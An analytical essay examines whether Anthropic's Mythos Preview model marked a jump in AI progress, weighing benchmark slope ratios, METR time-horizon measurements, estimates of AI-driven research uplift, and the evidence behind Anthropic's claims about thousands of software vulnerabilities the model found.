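A single jump with no acceleration would produce roughly the two published pairs of slopes, but a faster trend could produce them too. Anthropic's third break is harder to explain with one high score. If it came before Opus 4.5, as the order of the models suggests, the jump would be spread over a longer period and the ratio should fall below 1.86, but Anthropic reported no ratio that low. The trend may also have bent slightly before Mythos Preview.

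Opus 4.7 adds only limited evidence. Its score was close to the old trend line, which makes it less likely that a change in Anthropic's tests raised the scores of all its new models. The score also means that whatever raised Mythos Preview's result did not raise that of Opus 4.7, Anthropic's general-release model, by the same amount. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was above trend because of its larger size, which is one of several possible causes.

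Mythos Preview still scores about 4.5 points higher than Opus 4.7, so Opus 4.7 doesn't bring the frontier back to the earlier trend line. Testing for a lasting jump or a steeper slope requires the next model that beats Mythos Preview, so Opus 4.7 isn't included in Anthropic's slope calculation.

Opus 4.7's result also couldn't show whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research. Anthropic's staff had used an early version of Mythos Preview for 51 days when Opus 4.7 came out. Even if it had doubled the pace of research from the first day, and all the extra progress had gone into Opus 4.7, the gain would have been only 1.9 points. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 above the line, and given the error bars, that isn't precise enough to distinguish such a gain from no effect.

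Outsiders might have had to wait months for a better test. At 13.6 points a year, the old trend line doesn't reach Mythos Preview's score until early September 2026, so a model released before then could match the old trend exactly without advancing the frontier. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in late May, did not advance it, according to Anthropic (2026). In June, Anthropic described the capabilities of its next frontier model, Mythos 5, in automated AI research as "on the expected trendline". If Mythos 5 had a higher AECI score than Mythos Preview, it was above the old line.

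### Six, seven or eight months of progress

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes the figure in its title from the highest slope ratio, 4.28. Two months passed between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and two months at 4.28 times the old rate equals 8.6 months of progress. The analysis also estimated the scores from Anthropic's chart, at about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. That 8-point gain would have taken about six months at the old rate. The author noticed the mismatch and suggested that the chart reading might be inaccurate.

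Todd used the chart in the Opus 4.7 card to estimate six months of progress in two months. The numbers in that card suggest about seven months, the five-month lead plus the two months that passed, if Opus 4.6 was exactly on the line. If Opus 4.6 was already a point above it, Mythos Preview scored about 7 points higher than Opus 4.6, which is six months of progress. The 8.6-month figure is therefore the least reliable of the three, but all three show an unusually large gain for two months.

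The slope ratio is sensitive to small changes in Mythos Preview's score and date because the interval is so short. Each point of error in the score changes the ratio by 0.44 if the break is at Opus 4.6. Todd notes that a full release might have taken another month. Dating Mythos Preview a month later cuts the ratio from 3.6 to 2.4, while the distance above the old line only falls from 5.8 points to 4.7.

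It isn't clear whether the date should move earlier or later. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have announced Mythos Preview at an earlier stage than its other models, because a model it did not plan to sell needed less preparation. That would make the jump look too large. Zvi thought Anthropic had probably waited longer than usual to evaluate it, which would make the jump look too small.

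*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also considers what would happen if the faster pace continued, but says Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

### Rescaling the score to the public index

The AECI chart shows only Claude models. To compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google, the writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the scale of Epoch AI's public index. Zvi reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview broke the trend for Claude models but not the trend for the industry. Earlier Claude models had scored well below OpenAI's, and Mythos Preview was narrowly ahead.

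According to Todd, the conversion put Mythos Preview at about 161. Epoch AI finds that the public frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. At that rate, the frontier would reach about 159 in April 2026 if projected from o1-mini, the first model on the trend line, which scored 137, or about 161 if projected from o3, which scored 147 in April 2025. A score of 161 is therefore on the industry trend or slightly above it.

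Naam's calculation contains at least two possible errors. He used Claude Opus for the conversion, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that the score for Claude 3 Opus on his chart does not match the public one, though most of the other scores do. Anthropic also mistakenly gave the fixed score of 130, which belongs to the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to a later and better model with the same name. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic corrected this in the Opus 4.7 card.

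The wrong anchor made Anthropic's scores too high. Todd heard that Naam's conversion did not fully correct for this error, so the true figure may be a little under 161 and closer to the industry trend. If the error only shifted and stretched the whole scale, it did not change the slope ratio.

Epoch AI's scores for other Claude models allow a rough check. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives that model a score of 157 and Opus 4.6 a score of 156. Mythos Preview was about 4.5 points above Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's index, and about 7 points above Opus 4.6 on the corrected chart. Adding these gaps to the public scores gives 161.5 and 163. Both sums are imprecise because a point on Anthropic's index (AECI) may not equal a point on Epoch AI's (ECI). Given these sums and the uncertainty in the trend line, Mythos Preview could be anywhere from on the industry trend to about four points above it, or three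 and a half months ahead. Naam's conclusion is plausible, but a modest jump for the whole industry is also possible.

A reader of Todd's essay made the more basic point that both charts rely on scores Anthropic published, so the conversion can't serve as independent evidence of how good Mythos Preview is. If Anthropic had optimised its models for its internal benchmarks, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests it might have, the inflated scores would carry over to Naam's chart. The conversion also has to work at a level where no earlier Claude model had a score on either index.

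Greenblatt disputed that Naam's analysis was meaningful. Zvi mentions the objection without giving Greenblatt's argument, and takes a position between the two. He thinks comparing companies is meaningful, but that the forecast should compare Claude models with earlier Claude models. Whatever made Claude models score below their rivals on this index should affect Mythos Preview too. If it still matches their scores, its underlying ability must have risen more than the industry chart suggests.

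That argument holds if the old weakness persists. If Anthropic has fixed it, for example by making its models better at mathematics, the fix raises their scores once and gives no reason to expect faster gains afterward. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and long-running tasks, while the top end of Epoch AI's index depends more on mathematics. If so, the two indexes could disagree because Mythos Preview improved more at some skills than at others. Epoch AI later found a major advance in exploit development on a separate cybersecurity index.

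Naam's chart is the better guide to whether AI progress as a whole had sped up by April 2026, while the AECI chart is better for judging whether Anthropic's own progress had.

### Testing the index against METR's time horizon

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used the index to predict a result that nobody outside METR had seen. METR's 50% time horizon had been doubling about every three months since 2024. The paper divided three months by the slope ratio of 4.28 to get a doubling time of 0.7 months. At that rate, the horizon would double about 2.86 times in two months, rising from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87 hours.

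The prediction depends heavily on the slope ratio used. The table shows the same calculation for three other ratios, including 1, which means no acceleration.

| Speed of progress after Opus 4.6, relative to the old trend | Predicted 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19 hours |
| 1.86 | 28 hours |
| 3.6 | 62 hours |
| 4.28 | 87 hours |

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* fitted a straight line relating earlier models' AECI scores to the logarithm of their time horizons. For Mythos Preview, the line gave a horizon of 40.3 hours at 50% success and 5.5 hours at 80%. The fit was very close ($R^2$ above 0.99 for the 50% horizon), but two quantities that both rise steadily over time will usually fit well.

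METR then estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. A later comment under *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports these figures. The interval includes the prediction of 40 hours but not the prediction of 87.

This is weak evidence against 87 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks had an estimated length of 16 hours or more, so one extra success raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. METR had no tasks as long as 55 hours, so the top of the interval comes from extending a curve past the end of the data. METR also tested an early version in March, and the version Anthropic announced in April may have been better.

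The measurement doesn't confirm the jump either. With no acceleration, the predicted horizon is 19 hours, which fits METR's result as well as 40 hours does. Even a firm measurement well below 87 hours could mean that the slope ratio is too high, that the three-month doubling time is wrong, or that the AECI and the time horizon have stopped moving together.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had offered one other reason to expect a horizon above 40 hours. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview passed the mark for 40 hours of expert work on two of three research tasks. One of those two tasks asks a model to make a program run faster. Anthropic counts the model's best result on it, while METR's horizon requires success half the time. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.6, using experimental supporting software, had already reached a 427-fold speed-up on that task, compared with 399-fold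 for Mythos Preview. METR still put Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours.

The 80% horizon was a better test because METR has plenty of tasks of that length. Todd had named it in advance as a key result to watch and expected around 6 hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes, up from 1 hour and 10 minutes for Opus 4.6, which is 1.4 doublings. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives a by-eye estimate of three to four months per doubling since 2024. At that rate, the gain amounts to four to six months of progress in about two.

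Mythos Preview was therefore probably above trend on a measure that does not use Anthropic's benchmarks, though by less than its AECI score had predicted. Measuring a second model would have made the test stronger. The consultant's fit also predicted an 80% horizon of 2.6 hours for Opus 4.7, but METR did not measure that model.

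## What could cause a jump, and what outsiders can infer about it

If Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's earlier trend, forecasts for the next models depend on the cause. The table lists five possible causes. Several may have acted together, since a company that finds a better training method also has more reason to pay for a large training run.

| Possible cause | What the next models should look like | Public sign |
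|---|---|---|
| A much larger training run | Smaller gains until the supply of computing power catches up | Price per token |
| A lagging company catching up | Gains at the industry's pace | Competitors' scores on the same index |
| Training aimed at the tasks that benchmarks measure | Fast gains on those tasks, slower gains elsewhere | Scores on neglected benchmarks |
| A single research advance | A lasting lead over the old line, at the old slope | Scores of small, cheap models |
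| AI speeding up research | A lead that keeps growing | Researchers' output before the jump |

Todd considered several of these causes in spring 2026, along with the possibility that the score was a fluke. He thought the most plausible explanations were a fluke, a catch-up or an unusually large training run, but he did not rule out the others.

### Prices, competitors and neglected tests

AI companies rarely publish the size of their models, but they publish prices. They charge by the token (a word or piece of a word), and a larger model costs more to run per token. Todd notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times more and takes this as a sign that the model is about five times larger. The inference is rough because prices also include a profit margin and depend on how scarce chips are. Anthropic also had little reason to set a low price for a model that only vetted organisations could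 use.

The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its size multiplied by the amount of training data. A model five times larger needs five times the computation if the data stays the same, and 25 times if the data grows in proportion. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimates that computing power grows threefold a year. At that rate, even a fivefold increase would use up about a year and a half of growth, so Anthropic could hardly repeat it two months later. This is why Todd describes a large training run as bringing future capabilities into the present.

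Outsiders can test this explanation against release intervals, but only over several models. A long wait for the next big model or a series of small gains would fit it, but several more gains as large as Mythos Preview's, two months apart, would not. A single short interval is weak evidence because companies develop models in parallel, and Anthropic may have started on Mythos Preview long before it released Opus 4.6.

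According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR later saw Anthropic's computing figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's acceleration. That finding is about the company's pace over a year, so Mythos Preview's own lead could still be partly due to its size.

A whole industry can appear to accelerate when a faster-growing company catches up with the leader, even if no company has changed pace. Todd gives the example of the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. If one company has 10% of the revenue and grows 10-fold every year while the other grows 3.5-fold, their total grows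 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Similarly, an index of the best model at each date gets steeper on the day a company that has been improving faster overtakes the leader.

To check for narrow training, an analyst can look at tests that companies have had no reason to train for. The main example so far is Epoch AI's WeirdML result, which showed a steady trend while three other measures accelerated. Companies soon start training for such tests once people cite them, so the best check is a new private test that the analyst gives to both old and new models. Todd also likes revenue as a check because it is hard to game. Customers who pay more are probably getting something useful.

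Fast gains on long computer tasks could also come from more general skills. A model that learns to plan and correct its own errors might carry those skills from tasks that take weeks to tasks that take months, and in that case Todd expects the acceleration to continue. A reader of his essay doubted this, because being able to finish a feature over several weeks doesn't make a junior programmer ready to lead a project with a million lines of code. Scores on long tasks unlike those in training would help settle the question.

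Large research advances are rare. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example, and describes most progress between such advances as incremental work in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. A company can use a more efficient training method in all its models, so an advance of that kind should soon improve its cheaper models too. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement and was close to the old trend line. That fits a jump caused by model size better than one caused by a method that every model can use, although Opus 4.7 may have been too far along in development to benefit from a new method.

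The last possible cause, AI speeding up research, is the hardest to check from public evidence. Outsiders mostly have reports of how much faster individual people work, and estimating the overall rate of progress from those reports takes several steps.

### Why personal productivity is not progress

Suppose AI makes a share $s$ of a researcher's work $k$ times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes $(1-s)+s/k$, so the researcher's overall speed-up is

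$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

If AI does 60% of a researcher's work 10 times faster, the work takes $0.4+0.06=0.46$ of the old time, so the researcher is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did that 60% instantly, the researcher would be only 2.5 times as fast. To make the researcher four times as fast, AI would have to do 83% of the work 10 times faster.

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers. Anthropic has already run into it, because human review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code. Todd applies similar reasoning to Opus 4.6, the best model available to Anthropic's staff before Mythos Preview. Judging by its time horizons, he thinks it let researchers automate less than half of their work, which would make them less than twice as fast.

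People do more of the tasks that AI speeds up, but the formula assumes that they keep doing the same work. In its 2026 survey of AI users, METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. The dashboard would have taken far longer without AI, so the time saving is large, but the project hardly needed a dashboard. METR therefore separates speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) from value (how much more useful work the person produces with it).

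Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI assistance does not supply more of it. Economists often model two inputs of this kind with a Cobb-Douglas function. If AI multiplies research labour by $L$ and the computing power for experiments by $C$, the speed of research is multiplied by

$$L^{a}\,C^{1-a}$$

where $a$ is the weight of labour. If the two matter equally and computing power stays at its normal level, then $a=0.5$, $C=1$, and fourfold labour only doubles the speed of research. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that puts $a$ at roughly 0.55, in which case doubling takes about 3.5 times the labour.

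Faster research still does not speed up everything, because part of the progress in AI comes from larger training runs. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic. As Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), AI can double the overall rate only if better algorithms arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. To see why, let $f$ be the share of ordinary progress that comes from research. The overall rate is then multiplied by

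$$(1-f)+f\,L^{a}$$

With $f=2/3$, research has to go 2.5 times as fast to double this. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. She gives labour and computing power equal weight, so she squares the speedup to get the labour required, which is 4 to 9 times as much. The formula gives the following results with $f=2/3$ and Greenblatt's value of $a$.

| Research labour multiplied by | Speed of research | Overall rate of progress |
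|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

The rows for 1.6 and 4 are close to the overall estimates of 1.2 and 1.75 that others have attributed to Greenblatt. Anthropic's much more cautious view, that doubling progress would take about 40 times the labour, fits the same formula only if $a$ is about 0.25, which would make computing power matter three times as much as labour. The answer depends heavily on $a$ and $f$, and nobody outside the companies has good data on either.

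These figures also describe only the start of a speed-up. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each further improvement takes more work. A company that wants to stay at double speed without buying chips faster therefore needs an uplift that keeps growing. Cotra guesses that after several months of doubled progress the necessary uplift is about 10-fold, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

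### Eight times as much code

Anthropic has published one measure of output that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic cautions that the 8-fold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their quality.

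The 80% figure is even harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that no one knows how to convert the share of code that AI writes into a speed-up for engineers. An engineer could have an AI system write nearly all of their code and finish only slightly more work.

Kwa tried to work out what the 8-fold increase implies for researchers. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI has not helped with the rest of their work. Under a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, the uplift is then

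$$8^{0.5}\approx 2.8$$

He also checked whether this depends on how well code can replace other kinds of research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers soon have enough of it and spend less time coding, so producing 8 times as much code would require AI to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time on it, and a gain of about 5 times per hour is enough. The changes in coding time and in productivity per hour nearly offset each other, so the uplift stays between about 2.75 and 2.9. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the uplift falls to between about 2.3 and 2.7.

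The result is less robust to the other assumptions. Kwa used half as a typical guess for the share of time researchers spent coding, and he didn't vary it. The uplift is exactly 2 if the true share was a third and 4.3 if it was 70%. The quality of the code matters as much. With equal weights, the estimate drops below 2 if more than half of the new lines are padding.

Some of the extra lines of code are probably padding. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded by 1.83 times, the middle value that Kwa uses, the uplift is between 1.8 and 2.1. People also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, and some may write more because it has become fun. Kwa doubts that padding explains most of the increase, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was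 2.5 times the old level. Output then rose to 5.8 times the old level in early 2026 and later to 8 times. His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

One of them, Nate Rush, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure. Rush says that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. With that figure, Kwa's formula gives an uplift of only 1.6. Rush also questions which people the figure covers. Anthropic counts everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, and Kwa concedes that research would have sped up less if the extra output came mostly from people who don't do research. Anthropic could settle much of this by having reviewers grade samples of its old and new code.

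The increase to 8 came too late to matter for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff were using an early version of the model by February 24, so most of the work on it was done when they were merging about 2.5 times as much code as before. Taken at face value, that figure gives an uplift of 1.6 and, by the formula above, progress about 1.2 times as fast. This is well below the lowest slope ratio Anthropic measured.

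### How far to trust what people report

The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the research automation section of a February risk report from Anthropic, which included an earlier staff survey. METR concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

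METR's own survey, published in May 2026, covered 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much AI increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. If Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed when they answered, and the same ratio holds for them, their fourfold figure would correspond to an increase in value of roughly 1.9 to 2.7 times. Anthropic's question may already correct for part of this gap, since it covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway.

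Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they know its earlier findings and answer more carefully, but they may also do different work or be overcorrecting. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and people who like AI tools may have been more willing to take part.

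Those earlier findings come from a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, who picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers thought afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use it.

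Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* found that METR had dealt with most of the obvious objections. The developers estimated how long each task would take before they knew the result of the draw, so optimism about their own speed cancels out. They left only 13 tasks unfinished, split evenly between the two groups. Part of the slowdown may have come from overuse, since developers who used AI as they normally would lost less time than those who experimented with it or used it as much as possible.

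The trial's measurement of AI tools is now mainly of historical interest, since most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Its finding about self-reports is less dated. The developers misjudged AI's effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points and got the direction wrong.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out AI having no effect on how long tasks took.

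METR called these results unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and some refused to take part for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which are probably the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and couldn't say how long a single task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, found speed-ups from 5% to 25% depending on the task and the developer. It deliberately used assumptions that favoured high values, to see how much the missing tasks could matter.

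METR is redesigning the study. Its options include short, intensive experiments with higher pay, a fixed set of tasks that everyone has to do, and randomly assigning each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or for none. It has also tried a cheaper method that needs no control group. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared that with the time the person had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold.

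Those figures apply only to tasks on which people used the tool, so they correspond to $k$ in the formula for personal productivity. If such tasks make up 60% of a person's work, a $k$ of 1.5 gives an overall speed-up of 1.25, and a $k$ of 13 gives one of 2.2. The language model's time estimates may also be wrong, and some of the tasks were probably ones that nobody would have done by hand.

Recent evidence also challenges low estimates of uplift. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated in November that the pace had roughly doubled, and tentatively credited about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If METR is right, then AI helps researchers more than Greenblatt thought, or computing power holds them back less. Cotra's figure of about 10-fold is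 close to the 12-fold that some Anthropic staff now report, though METR treats their answers as very weak evidence. But Cotra derives her figure from the doubling by assuming that AI caused most of it, so the figure can't be used as evidence that AI did.

### Indicators of AI research automation

Better evidence would come from how a company spends its money and how its staff spend their time. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures, some of which track human oversight of AI research. Several of the others bear on the causes of a jump:

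- **Compute efficiency** is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed score. A large fall would favour a research advance or AI-assisted research over a bigger training run.
- **The distribution of compute** shows how a company divides its chips between activities. If AI is doing more of the research, a growing share should go to running models internally.
- **The capital share** is the part of research spending that goes to computing. It should rise as AI replaces labour, but it also rises whenever a company builds larger data centres.
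- **Researchers' time** could come from tracking software, although staff may object to it. Kwa wants this figure as well, because it would show how well code substitutes for other research work.
- **Headcount** may fall if AI replaces researchers. A growing company can automate a lot of its work while it continues to hire, so a rising headcount is weak evidence against automation.

Chan and colleagues consider headcount, the capital share and the distribution of compute relatively easy for companies to report. They suggest that outsiders working from public sources start with headcount and the distribution of compute. They expect companies to treat some of the data as commercially sensitive and suggest that governments could collect it in confidence and publish industry totals. They think no measure is reliable alone, so they recommend reading several together.

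Todd adds the rental price of AI chips as a sign that anyone can follow. It has usually fallen by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. If AI systems could do the work of skilled staff, companies would bid for chips until the price approached the value of that work. One chip rents for about $2 an hour and, by Todd's estimate, can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, so the price would have a long way to rise. Ordinary demand for programming tools also raises the price, so it is a poor guide to what is happening inside research teams.

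Chan and colleagues point out that most existing tests cover software engineering and measure little of research judgment. Anthropic has tried to measure judgment using its researchers' own work sessions. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had made an unhelpful choice, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

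## Checking the hacking claims from published evidence

Outsiders can check claims about hacking more directly than claims about research speed, because anyone can read the code of open-source software and its maintainers usually publish their fixes. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. That would support a jump in ability only if the flaws were real and earlier models would have missed them.

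### What readers could check in April

Fewer than 1% of the flaws had been fixed by then, so Carlini and colleagues could describe only a few. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines over a network. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have tested heavily with automated tools. A third, in the operating system FreeBSD, let an attacker with no account on a machine take complete control of it.

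Readers could compare the code before and after each fix and look up when programmers wrote the faulty lines. These examples are good evidence that the model found real flaws that people had missed for many years. They provide little evidence about the thousands of others, because Anthropic chose which to present. The examples also vary in importance. Anthropic did not consider the FFmpeg flaw critical and thought attackers would struggle to use it.

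New flaws have an advantage over benchmarks built from old ones as evidence of skill, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on known flaws in Linux, the model sometimes cited published instructions for exploiting them.

In April, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of documents about some of the undisclosed flaws. A hash function turns a document into a short string of characters, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string or to write a different document with the same string. Once Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one from April. A match proves that Anthropic had that exact document in April, but not that the flaw is real. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files could even be empty. Anthropic promised to publish each document within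 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker, which meant by August 20 at the latest for flaws it had reported by April 7.

Anthropic estimated the figure of "thousands" from 198 reports that its security contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors' severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Anthropic reasoned that if the remaining reports were equally good, it had over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* criticised the company for basing such a large claim on so few reviews.

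The main problem with the 89% figure is how Anthropic picked the reports. A second copy of the model first discarded those it thought wrong or unimportant, and Anthropic then sent the most severe of the rest to the contractors. The reviewed reports may therefore be better than the ones left out. The small number of reviews matters less, because with 198 of them the sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way.

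### Why agreement on severity doesn't reveal false alarms

The share of a tool's reports that are correct is its precision. It depends on how good the tool is and also on how common flaws are in the code. Let $b$ be the share of functions (small units of code) that contain a flaw, $s$ the share of flawed functions that the tool flags, and $f$ the share of sound functions that it flags by mistake. Then

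$$\text{precision}=\frac{s\,b}{s\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose a tool flags 90% of flawed functions and 5% of sound ones, and someone runs it on 10,000 functions.

| | Half of the functions have a flaw | 1 in 1,000 has a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed functions | 5,000 | 10 |
| Flawed functions flagged | 4,500 | 9 |
| Sound functions flagged | 250 | about 500 |
| Precision | 95% | 1.8% |

The tool is equally good in both cases. When flaws are rare, as they are in well-tested software, reviewers could agree with its severity ratings for all nine real flaws, and 98% of its reports would still be false.

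Carlini and colleagues did not say whether the 198 reports included any that the contractors rejected. If the 198 did include rejected reports, at most 11% were false alarms, because nobody can confirm the severity of a flaw that doesn't exist. If Anthropic left out the rejected reports, there could have been any number of false alarms despite the 89% agreement on severity.

If a second check removes 99% of the false alarms in the right-hand column and keeps the nine real flaws, about five false alarms remain and precision rises to 64%. Anthropic has such a check for memory errors, which occur when a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Software can detect these errors while the program runs, and Anthropic had not encountered a false alarm among the ones it found in FFmpeg. A mistake in the rules about who may log in doesn't usually cause a crash, so a person has to judge whether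 it is real.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie asked Anthropic for the missing rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. They argued that without it nobody could tell whether the published examples were typical. They also called for independent audits, mandatory publication of aggregate performance figures and funded access for academic researchers. They wanted wider access partly because language models do best on software similar to their training data, so results from popular open-source projects may not carry over to medical devices or industrial control systems.

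### What reviewers and software makers have confirmed

Anthropic supplied part of the answer in May, when it began publishing counts for each stage of its review. The table compares the May figures, reported in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, with the November figures on Anthropic's vulnerability dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The November figures include flaws found by other Claude models.

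| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws in open-source software | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 (91%) | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

A precision of 94% among reviewed findings is high enough to rule out the worst fears about false alarms in what Anthropic sends to the firms. But Schneier and Lie had asked for the precision of the unfiltered output, which this figure doesn't measure. The firms had not reviewed 31,590 of the candidates, so the share of all candidates that are real could be anywhere from 16%, if all of those are false, to 99%, if all of them are real. The true share is probably much closer to the upper end, but Anthropic could narrow the range by having the firms review only a few hundred candidates picked at random.

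Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also defines "real" broadly, including flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Some totals fell between October and November because Anthropic discovered that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of its other findings.

Fixes are better evidence, because the maintainers don't work for Anthropic and have to decide that a flaw is worth their time. They had fixed 12% of the reported flaws by November. The low share is weak evidence against the other reports. Anthropic says several maintainers were badly short of time and some asked it to report more slowly. Anthropic also probably misses some fixes that maintainers make without announcing them.

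Readers can now examine far more cases than in April. The dashboard lists about 95 public entries from CVE, the standard catalogue of known vulnerabilities, in software that includes Linux, OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and LibreOffice. When the disclosure period for a finding ends, Anthropic publishes the underlying document, and anyone can check it against a public ledger of hashes. The ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hashes, so only someone who saved an old copy of the ledger can confirm when an entry appeared. The ledger also covers only the 7,349 findings that Anthropic has reported, plans to report or has since withdrawn, so there is no public record of most candidates.

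The later data also show that the severity ratings were less reliable than the 89% suggested. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real, but only 1,094, or 62% of those assessed, to be of high or critical severity. Multiplying that rate by all 6,202 findings with those ratings gives Anthropic's estimate of nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

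On the dashboard, the firms' ratings match Claude's exactly for 88% of 1,868 findings, almost the same as in April. Agreement is lower for the 302 findings that Claude rated critical. The firms agreed on only 170 of those, or 56%, and rated most of the others high. The dashboard comparison is also more favorable than the May review, probably because it covers only findings on the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to reporting severe ones.

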